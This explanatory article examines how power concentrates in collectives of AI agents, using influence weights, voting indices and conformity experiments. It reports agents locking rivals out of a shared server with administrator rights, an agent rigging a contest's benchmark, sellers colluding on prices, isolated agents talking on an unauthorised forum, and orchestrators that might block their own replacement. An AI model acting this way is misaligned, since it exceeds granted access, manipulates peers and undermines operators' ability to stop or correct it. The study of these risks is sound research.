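# Concentration of power among AI agents and the risk of autocratic factions in AI collectives

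## AI collectives and the forms of power within them

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Agents form an AI collective when they influence one another through messages, shared resources or joint decisions. Companies already use collectives to write software and to search it for security flaws. Some agents have more influence over decisions than others, and AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether one agent, or a small group, could come to decide for the rest.

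Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small collective of AI agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Every agent received the same instructions and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent then ruled on whether each reported flaw was real and new. The collective ran on a model called Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws. The agents chose where to search, built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

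No agent in this group gives orders, but some have more power than others. The arbiter's power is the most obvious, because a flaw it rejects does not count, even if the other 45 agents disagree. Reviewers can help or block a finding before it reaches the arbiter. An agent whose forum posts the others read and follow can steer the search without holding any position. Separate machines limit the agents' power over each other, because an agent cannot easily lock a colleague out of a computer they do not share.

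### How agents work and how they connect

Nearly all such agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts. A model on its own can only produce text. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, explains how added software lets it use tools. The prompt describes the tools, such as a database search. The model writes a call to one of them, the software runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step, until it judges the task complete. The field has no settled definition of "agent", and Weber uses the word more loosely, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response.

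The surrounding software, not the model, holds the credentials, so an agent can do anything that software will run for it, but nothing else. The prompt defines an agent more than the model does. One model can serve as leader, worker and judge in the same system, and whoever writes the prompts assigns these roles.

The usual way to connect agents is to put an orchestrator over them, an agent appointed to give tasks to other agents and combine their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends this as the design to start with and gives the example of code review. One subordinate agent checks for security holes, another checks the tests, another the style, and the orchestrator merges their reports. If the security agent finds something that bears on a colleague's work, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the news along.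 After several such handovers, details often go missing. The guide describes other arrangements too, and the strong position moves from one to the next:

| Arrangement | Who settles what each agent does | How information travels | Strongest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subordinates | The orchestrator | Through the orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Team of long-lived workers | A coordinator, with workers claiming tasks from a queue | Results go to the coordinator; workers see little of each other's findings | The coordinator |
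| Message bus | Incoming events set off the work | A router delivers messages to the agents that subscribe to a topic | The router |
| Shared store | The agents themselves | Every agent reads and writes directly | None by design, though one agent may decide when the work is finished |

All of these normally have a single owner. Agents working for different people or firms can also interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expected large populations of such agents, acting as personal assistants and representatives. Nobody appoints an orchestrator in such a loose network, and the agents may have incompatible goals. A collective can even form against its operators' intentions. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports a case in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents began communicating with one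 another on an unauthorised forum.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, give the case of independent agents a mathematical form. Agent *i* has an internal state *hᵢ*, roughly its present view of things. At each step *t* an exchange function *φ* takes the states of all the agents and determines the social information *dᵢ* that each of them receives. The agent combines this with *eᵢ*, its own observation of the environment, and moves to a new state:

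*hᵢ*(*t*+1) = *fᵢ*(*eᵢ*(*t*+1), *dᵢ*(*t*+1))

where *fᵢ* is the agent's way of learning. Every agent is a source and a receiver at once, so the picture looks egalitarian. But nothing in the formula obliges *φ* to treat agents alike. It may carry one agent's output to the whole collective and another's to nobody. Ferrarotti and colleagues themselves list dependency on powerful agents and unequal influence among the risks.

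### A collective without a centre

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu et al., 2024) proposes a collective of AI units with no central authority. Each unit runs on its own small device, close to its sensors, and keeps learning while in use, whereas an ordinary model stops learning once its developers release it. The units share what they have learned by sending each other selected data, descriptions of the tasks they are working on, or pieces of their trained networks that other units can plug in.

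Soltoggio and colleagues envisage computer security as one use of their design. A unit that meets a new kind of attack works out a defence and passes it on, so the other units are protected without having suffered the attack. Units follow no central timetable for sharing. They broadcast new knowledge when they find it or request it when a task requires it, and they can join or leave at any time. Each unit must be able to combine its own experience with what others send, reuse old knowledge on new tasks, request and send specific knowledge, and organise all this with its peers without any authority above them. If some units fail, the collective loses only part of its knowledge. The units also keep their own goals, and Soltoggio and colleagues regard this independence as a safety feature.

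Soltoggio and colleagues propose a collective meant to have no unequal positions, but they write that one with very many agents "might require hubs or communication nodes", much as people depend on search engines and large data centres to find things on the internet. A hub is an agent through which an unusually large share of a collective's communication passes. One medical-imaging system that they review already has hubs, in the form of nodes that gather knowledge from local sub-networks. They also think the collective may need a way to find out which agents know what. An agent that answers that question for everybody could favour some sources over others. These are engineering remarks about scale, not predictions, and the proposal assumes that agents do not share knowledge in order to deceive or undermine each other.

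### Five sources of power

Power over other agents can come from controlling information, shared resources, access rights, votes, or the tasks those agents perform.

An agent controls information when the others depend on it for what they know. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how openly an agent did this. In one version, a visible leader sent the team summaries under its own name. In another, a hidden orchestrator edited and redistributed the team's messages. The workers in that version, whose instructions called them equal team members, saw only a notice that team policy had changed. Workers can allow for a leader's slant if they know there is a leader, but these workers had no reason to think they had one.

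An agent can gain power over others by controlling shared resources such as computing time, money and files. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, first gave its coding agents equal status and let them coordinate through one shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Some agents kept the lock too long or never released it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the agents holding the lock were seeking an advantage, but they still held up the others.

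Access rights are permissions to read, change, run or shut down parts of a system. In another of its experiments, Anthropic gave three agents the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, on one server where they all had administrator rights. These rights let an agent lock another's account or block its connection, and in many runs one agent did so to end the dispute. Access rights deserve particular attention because an agent that removes the others' access can also remove their means of getting it back.

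When a collective decides by voting, a bloc of agents can decide the outcome, and so can whoever frames the question. Some runs of the server dispute ended in a negotiated contest that the fastest program would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to its rivals but would probably favour Rust. The rivals accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the program to the Rust agent. Software agents are also easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so a rule of one agent, one vote rewards anyone able to start more agents.

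An orchestrator's ordinary power is control over other agents' tasks. It can assign work and reject the results. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) studies manager agents that review workers' output and can send it back, a design it calls increasingly common. An agent that controls tasks tends to control information too. In the coding teams that the AI company Cohere tested in October 2026, described in @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a leader receives the whole assignment and each worker sees only its own piece.

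Designers can also separate these powers. After the trouble with locks, Cursor divided its agents into planners, which create tasks, workers, which carry them out, and a judge, which decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) compared the result to a software team with hundreds of members. The planners have great influence over the work but don't decide whether it continues. An orchestrator that assigned the tasks, summarised the results and chose when to stop would hold all of these powers. Because they can be divided or combined in this way, any single measure, such as the number of messages each agent sends, can miss which agents hold power.

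### Leaders, coalitions and factions

A coalition is a group of agents that coordinate their actions for a shared advantage. Anthropic observed one in a simulated market where between three and eight agents sold the same product and could communicate over a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. A faction is a lasting coalition that pursues its members' ends at the expense of the rest of the collective. The sellers were not a faction, because the agreement included all of them and its cost would fall on buyers. If three of eight sellers had worked together over many rounds to drive out the other five, they would have been a faction.

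In an autocratic structure, one agent or faction decides for all, and the others can neither overrule nor remove it. A collective with a leader is not necessarily autocratic. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, it named one agent chief executive in some of the runs and told the rest to take assignments from it. That agent held its position because of a line in a prompt, which the experimenters could have removed.

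Subordinate agents in most orchestrated systems, like the subordinates of an autocrat, cannot dismiss the agent in charge. Many of them exist for only one subtask. An ordinary orchestrator usually differs from an autocrat because a person outside the collective can stop it, replace it or reverse its decisions. If the orchestrator gains the means to prevent that, or if nobody is watching closely enough to act, this difference disappears, even though the agent is still called an orchestrator. Some operators already have weak controls. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports survey findings that 21% of enterprises cannot halt runaway spending by agents in real time. Operators may need to stop other agent activities too, and spending is among the easier ones to meter.

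Power held by agents also differs from power that people gain by commanding them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI systems loyal to them to seize control of a state. In that scenario people end up in charge, whereas in an autocratic AI collective an agent or a faction of agents makes the decisions.

### How common AI collectives are

Many people use a small collective without asking for one. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that mainstream products already ran several copies of a model on a single request. Grok 4 Heavy ran agents in parallel, and Claude Code handed subtasks to subordinate agents. Collectives that run a substantial part of an organisation's work are much rarer. Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations between April and June 2026, and 15% reported scaled, orchestrated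 use of multiple agents. Every organisation in the sample was at least piloting agents, so the share among all US organisations is presumably lower. In an international survey of more than 1,300 executives by Tata Consultancy Services, 9% said their companies use agents able to coordinate work safely across different business applications, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

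Higher figures usually count agents of any kind, including those that work alone. According to McKinsey's surveys, as reported in NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain*, about 40% of large firms and 22% of smaller ones use agents at scale. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* argues that AI remains largely a "single-player technology", in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents, and the organisation as a whole gains little from it.

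Cost limits the use of AI collectives. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says they use three to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which developers meter a model's work) as a single agent needs for an equivalent task. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that adding agents mostly increases speed, with quickly diminishing gains on harder problems. Research laboratories have been less deterred. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, many observers credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

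Most AI collectives now in use are centralised. Weber reports that designs with a central controller dominated in 2025, at least among the published case studies on one development platform. Anthropic describes true multiagent systems, meaning long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, as "still in their infancy". Researchers can therefore study appointed orchestrators in daily use, but they can observe struggles among equals mainly in experiments. This may change, since 25% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey expected most of their agents to coordinate with each other across business functions within two years, and 58% expected it within four.

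## How to tell whether power in a collective is concentrated

A useful measure of power has to start from outcomes, because a count of messages can miss who holds power. This means measuring how much of the final opinion comes from each agent when they form a shared opinion, or how often one agent's vote changes the result when they vote. Both can be calculated exactly in simple mathematical models, but the results need careful interpretation when the agents are language models, and neither measure is enough to identify an autocrat.

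### Influence on a shared opinion

The DeGroot model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, describes a group whose members repeatedly average one another's opinions. Each opinion is a number, such as the probability that a reported security flaw is real. Each agent gives a fixed weight to every agent it listens to, including itself, and its weights add up to 1. In each round, it replaces its opinion with the weighted average of those agents' current opinions.

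In a group of one hub and two peers, the hub puts a weight of 0.8 on its own opinion and 0.1 on each peer's. Each peer puts 0.5 on its own opinion and 0.5 on the hub's, and ignores the other peer. If the hub starts out certain that the flaw is real (1) and both peers are certain that it is not (0), then after one round the hub is at 0.8 and the peers are at 0.5. After two rounds they are at 0.74 and 0.65, and all three eventually settle at about 0.71. The group ends up much closer to the hub's initial view, even though the peers were in the majority.

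An agent's influence weight is the share of the collective's final opinion that traces back to that agent's starting opinion. There is a way to find it without running the rounds. Each agent passes on its own influence to the agents it listens to, in proportion to the weight it gives them. If *h* is the hub's influence weight and *p* is each peer's, then:

*h* = 0.8*h* + 0.5*p* + 0.5*p*

*p* = 0.1*h* + 0.5*p*

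*h* + 2*p* = 1

The second equation gives *p* = *h*/5, so the hub's weight is 5/7 and each peer's is 1/7. An agent gains more from an influential agent's attention than from a marginal agent's. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages, uses a closely related calculation.

The three weights can be summarised in a single figure by dividing 1 by the sum of their squares. This gives 49/27, or about 1.8, whereas three equal weights would give 3. If the agents' starting errors are independent and of similar size, the group's final opinion is about as accurate as the average of 1.8 agents' opinions, even though the operator is running three agents.

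Adding more agents would hardly reduce the concentration. If the hub spreads its remaining 0.2 over a thousand peers and each peer still puts 0.5 on the hub, the hub's influence weight is still 5/7, and the collective is still equivalent to fewer than two equal agents. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved the general result that as a group of DeGroot averagers grows, its opinion converges to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. If an agent keeps a fixed share of the influence, its error remains in the final opinion however many others join. A small group can have the same effect if everyone else gives it at least some minimum weight, even indirectly.

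The theorem assumes that each agent starts with an independent estimate that is right on average, and that no agent's estimate is close to perfect. It also assumes that the agents never revise how much they trust one another, and that their opinions eventually settle instead of oscillating forever. Golub and Jackson also found that how quickly a group agrees has no bearing on whether it is right.

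### Whether language models behave this way

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested the DeGroot model on groups of 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Prompts specified how much weight each agent should give to itself and its neighbours, and a separate model scored the messages from "against" to "for". The agents usually came to agree, at about the speed the DeGroot model predicts. But the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Gemini leaned against Bitcoin, and groups that began with a large majority in favour could still turn against it.

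In single exchanges, Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gave a model a stated level of confidence in a claim, showed it a peer's figure and recorded its revised figure. A model that averaged the two would give a number between them, but across eight small open models, 22% to 68% of the revised figures fell outside that range. On a stricter count, which allows for the models' drift when no peer sends a message, the share was 4% to 38%. Dhayalkar then had real groups of twelve agents discuss claims over several kinds of network, including a star, in which every message passes through one agent. Changing the network moved the groups' final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

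Other researchers have found similar departures, though not for every language model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families adopt opinions outside the range present in the group. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds built-in biases and a preference for like-minded agents to the DeGroot model to describe how agents behave. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents fitted it worst. Dhayalkar cautions that results from language models with at most nine billion parameters may not carry over to the much larger ones from leading laboratories.

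Influence weights calculated from a wiring diagram are therefore a first guess. A better method is to change one agent's starting opinion, run the discussion again and measure how much the outcome changes. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. Leave-one-out changes only one agent at a time. It can miss an agent whose contribution another agent duplicates, because changing either one alone makes no difference. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging an agent's effect over all the sets of other agents that might change along with it, but it requires many more runs. If the outcome hardly changes whichever agent is changed, no agent has much influence. The underlying model's bias then determines the outcome, and the person who chose the model has more power over the outcome than any member of the collective.

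### Power in a vote

An agent's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often an agent's vote is decisive. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and it is named after John Banzhaf. The index considers every combination of agents that could pass a proposal, and an agent is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without it. An agent's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these counts across all agents.

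Suppose agent A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51:

| Winning combination | Votes | Critical agents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A holds three of the five critical positions, so its index is 3/5, while B and C have 1/5 each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because either of them can take A past the quota, and without A they have only 50 votes together. If just one vote moves from B to A, A can pass anything alone, and the indices become 1, 0 and 0.

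The index treats every combination of agents as equally likely, as if each agent voted by tossing a coin. It is therefore suitable for judging a set of rules before anyone knows how the agents will vote, but less so once some of them reliably vote together.

### A high score is not yet autocracy

A trusted expert that the others freely follow can have a very high influence weight. In the example of the hub and two peers, let the variance of the hub's error be a fifth of each peer's. The most accurate way to combine the three opinions is then to weight them 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which are precisely the weights that made the hub look dominant. Experiments also suggest that concentration can help or harm depending on who is at the centre. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents in networks of 100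 decide how much effort to spend on messages from others. Where stronger models had become central, a greater tendency to favour prominent agents improved the group's answers. Where weaker models had become central, reducing that tendency improved them. (Prominent agents came up more often as possible contacts, so the experiment's own rules account for part of the concentration.)

An expert agent's influence weight is the same whether its followers could stop relying on it or have no other source. This difference matters when the expert starts making mistakes. Followers that check its record and reduce their trust will soon lower its influence, but followers that can't check it, or whose prompts require them to accept its answers, will adopt its mistakes.

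The same problem arises in a voting system with an orchestrator. If the orchestrator makes every decision alone, its Banzhaf index is 1 and each of its three workers has an index of 0. If a new rule lets any two workers replace it, the orchestrator has an index of 0 on the question of replacement and each worker has 1/3. The indices for everyday decisions stay the same, even though the workers can now dismiss the orchestrator.

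Concentration and autocracy therefore need separate evidence. A score close to 1 shows that one agent dominates the decisions under study. To call the arrangement autocratic, an investigator must also show that it is not contestable, meaning that the other agents can neither overrule the dominant agent nor remove it. A written rule that lets workers replace their orchestrator doesn't prove that they can. Workers that see the project only through the orchestrator's summaries may never learn that they have reason to replace it, and workers that don't know they have an orchestrator cannot vote it out. An orchestrator with administrator rights might cancel the vote. Operators could test for this in a trial run by instructing the orchestrator to resist, ordering its replacement, and checking whether the replacement takes effect.

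### What the scores leave out

An agent that has only a veto can be more powerful than its middling index suggests. Suppose a software change needs approval from two of three reviewers and from an arbiter. The arbiter is critical to all four winning combinations and each reviewer to two, so the arbiter's index is 2/5 and each reviewer's is 1/5. The arbiter can block any change but cannot pass one alone, which limits its power on most matters. It becomes more dangerous if its veto also covers proposals to replace it or change the rules. Nobody can then remove it without its consent, and it can block changes until the reviewers adopt the plan it prefers. Its index for ordinary changes is 2/5 with or without this wider veto.

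A gatekeeper can have no votes at all and still determine the result. Let three agents choose between plans X, Y and Z by majority, comparing two plans at a time:

- Agent 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Agent 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Agent 3 prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Suppose three agents vote on plans X, Y and Z, two at a time, and a gatekeeper with no vote sets the order. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The plan introduced last therefore wins, so the gatekeeper can get any of the three chosen. Each voter's Banzhaf index is 1/3 and the gatekeeper's is 0. The gatekeeper's influence weight may also be close to 0, because it can pass on or hold back other agents' messages without adding an opinion. Betweenness, a measure from network research, suits this position better because it counts how many of the shortest routes between other agents run through a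 given agent. The gatekeeper's power is contestable if the voters can escape its control by proposing plans themselves, changing the order or contacting one another directly.

Ten copies of one model can produce the opposite of the expert's case, with scores that look equal and power that is not. Put the ten copies in a collective with five other agents, one vote each, and require eight votes to pass a proposal. If each copy counts as a separate agent, all fifteen have an index of 1/15. But if the copies always vote alike, they amount to a single voter with ten votes. That voter's index is 1, and the five others have no power at all. The copies need not have agreed on anything, or even have communicated. (Agents that differ can get a similar result by binding themselves to vote as a bloc.)

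Copies also undermine the argument that a large group will find the truth. Golub and Jackson assume independent errors, but copies of one model tend to share theirs. If *n* agents have errors of equal size and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are as accurate as about 1.8 independent agents, the same number as for the hub and its two peers. With a correlation of 1, they are no more accurate than one agent, however evenly influence is spread. Some of Dhayalkar's simulated populations, each built from a single model, confidently agreed on false claims in this way.

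Identical copies should count as one agent for votes and accuracy to the extent that they choose alike when given the decision in question. Different prompts or information can make them disagree, so their past votes are better evidence of how alike they choose than the fact that they share a model. Copies should count separately for positions and access rights, since one may hold an administrator's password that the others lack. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave all the agents in a group the same model, prompt and tools, and a minority still came to do a disproportionate share of the work. Researchers who want to treat copies as a group can use the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that allows for groups fixed in advance.

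Copies also make contestability harder to test. If the workers dismiss an orchestrator and a copy with the same prompt replaces it, the collective may be run just as before.

### Measured inequality among language-model agents

Much of the available data comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Researchers often summarise inequality there with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all have equal shares, to 1, when one has everything. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied 15,083 active accounts over the site's first twelve days and found a Gini of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. Attention was far more unequal than output, and only about 1% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reported a Gini of 0.839 for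 activity. The data have serious gaps, because the site did little to verify that agents rather than people ran the accounts, and Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post.

Upvotes measure attention, and an agent can attract a lot of attention without changing how others behave. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared what Moltbook agents wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post. On average, their later posts were no more similar to that post than their earlier ones. The paper also calculated PageRank scores from each day's comments. The top agents' share fell sharply after the first few days, and the agents at the top kept changing. This is strong evidence against a lasting elite on Moltbook in that period, despite the extremely high Gini coefficient for upvotes.

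Gatekeeping positions on Moltbook were more concentrated than activity. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, found that the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement but about 46% of betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between other agents in the network. The agents in these positions would have considerable power if the others relied on Moltbook for information, but Li and colleagues' findings suggest that most of the others took little information from it.

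Collectives that work on shared tasks are closer to the systems companies use. Venkatesh and Cui recorded more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and reasoning problems. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of participating agents made up to about a third of the contributions, 24 percentage points more than an equal share. The gap was smaller in smaller groups. The study counted contributions to the reasoning, so a busy subordinate would rank above an orchestrator that made a few decisive choices.

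Scores in a competition can also be unequal. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) found that four agents held about half of the total score in late October 2026 and ten held more than 92%. The Gini coefficient for scores was about 0.58, with a wide margin of error (0.41 to 0.72). It was 0.745 for a count closer to the agents' raw activity, and the study attributes the lower figure for scores to the arena's taxes and refunds. However, a leading score does not give an agent authority over the others, and neither scores nor shares of work and attention show whether the others could remove a leading agent.

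*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence, because it traces whose descriptions of abstract shapes the other participants adopt. People and AI agents had similar influence overall. But when agents made up 50% or 75% of a group, some agents had far more influence than the group's average, which did not happen at lower proportions. Some of this may be chance, since a group with more agents is more likely to include an unusual one.

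## How agents conform and how a minority can move the rest

Conformity alone can lead a collective to settle on one position, without a hub, an orchestrator or any other agent in charge. Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt what most others have chosen, whatever its own evidence. It gives no particular agent power over the rest, but it gives a committed minority, a small group that holds to one choice regardless of what the others do, a chance to sway them.

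### Agreement without a leader

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026) tested ten language models on a choice with no right answer. Half the agents in each group started with one meaningless label, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current labels, and asked it which label to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. The researchers also swapped the labels at random so that a model's slight preference for one letter could not decide the result.

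Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. When a group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B failed to agree, the researchers divided it according to the agents' labels and ran each part again. They repeated this until the parts were small enough to agree.

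The results follow a simple formula. Let *m* be the lead of the first label over the second, as a share of the group, so that *m* is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the first label. The probability that the next agent picks the first label is:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and *β* is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. An agent with a *β* of 0 chooses at random, and the higher *β* is, the more reliably the agent joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbors. The formula fits every model in the experiment except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

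Suppose 50 agents are divided 30 to 20, so *m* is 0.2. If agents copied one another at random, the next agent would join the majority with a probability of 60%, and the majority would on average neither grow nor shrink. With a *β* of 3, the probability is 77%, so the lead tends to grow. With a *β* of 1, it is just under 60%, and the lead fades away. A lasting majority therefore needs a *β* above 1.

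Complete agreement requires an even higher *β*. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite label with a probability of roughly *e*^(−2*β*). A group of *N* agents will therefore have about *N*·*e*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any moment, and this number falls below one only when *β* is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With a *β* of 1.5, a group of 50 would stay around 93% agreement.

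In most of the models *β* also gets weaker as the group grows. The largest group that can agree is the one at which the falling *β* meets the rising threshold:

| Model | Estimated largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest group tested |

Informal human groups usually reach 150 to 300 people, which is why the paper's title refers to going beyond human scale. The comparison is loose because, as ScienceAlert points out, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices. All ten models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024. The more capable ones could generally coordinate in larger groups, so the size limits for current models may be much higher.

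Newer models still conform, at least when tested one at a time. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 generations fill the blank in each sentence 100 times. Each model then chose between its favourite word and an alternative, after reading that up to ten other (fictitious) participants had all picked the alternative. When the alternative was a word the model sometimes used anyway, ten participants raised its share of the choices by 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But when the alternative was far in meaning from the favourite word, no model's choices shifted by more than 2 points. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

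### Conventions and committed minorities

The agents in De Marzo's experiment could see the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) showed that agents can reach a common choice even when they meet only one other agent at a time. Two agents, drawn at random, each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention a larger group.

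When 24 agents had ten names to choose from, they all settled on the same name within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. The oldest model, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

Some names won far more often than chance would explain. When the only options were Q and M, all 40 groups running on Llama 3 70B settled on M, as did all 40 running on Llama 3.1 70B and 26 of the 40 running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing a single agent with no memory would not have revealed this preference, because such agents picked each name about equally often. The imbalance came from how agents reacted to their first encounters. After failing to match twice, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

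Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established name. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one name, and put in committed agents that always used the other. Below a certain number of committed agents, the group stayed mixed. Above it, everyone changed over. The number depended on the model and on whether the established name was the stronger one, M, or the weaker one, Q:

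| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of 25%, but no single threshold held for language models. One committed agent was enough in one case, while in another the committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M with no committed agents. The exact figures are rough, because each rests on at most ten runs, and the Llama 3 tests used only three runs and a shorter memory. The gap between the last two columns matters more, because it shows that a minority can move the group much more easily in a direction the model already tends to go.

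### The effect of group size

Changing only the number of agents can change which option wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same naming game with pairs of socially loaded words. Running thousands of language-model agents would have cost too much, so they measured how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every possible sequence of up to five encounters (1,365 cases). They used these probabilities to simulate groups, and direct runs with the models gave very similar results.

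Larger groups were more predictable. When groups of GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can lead a small group to settle on either word, but in a large group these accidents cancel out and a slight, consistent bias towards one word decides the outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

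Group size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" tended to pick "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also depends on the model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents on all four models started with nearly the same leanings, but groups running on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while those on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

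These groups nearly always agreed, whatever their size, although large Llama groups failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs. De Marzo's larger groups often could not agree. Flint and colleagues note that De Marzo's agents saw everyone's choice, while theirs saw only their own encounters. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, biases still grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals occur in that version of the game. An operator that tests a collective with five agents and then runs it with five hundred could therefore get a different outcome, even if no agent tried to cause it.

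### Positions that outlast the minority

A minority may not need to stay for its choice to last. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels with 100 pairs of real options, from cats and dogs to rehabilitative and punitive justice. They used nine newer models, including small versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Since models have leanings on such matters, the formula needs another term:

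*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

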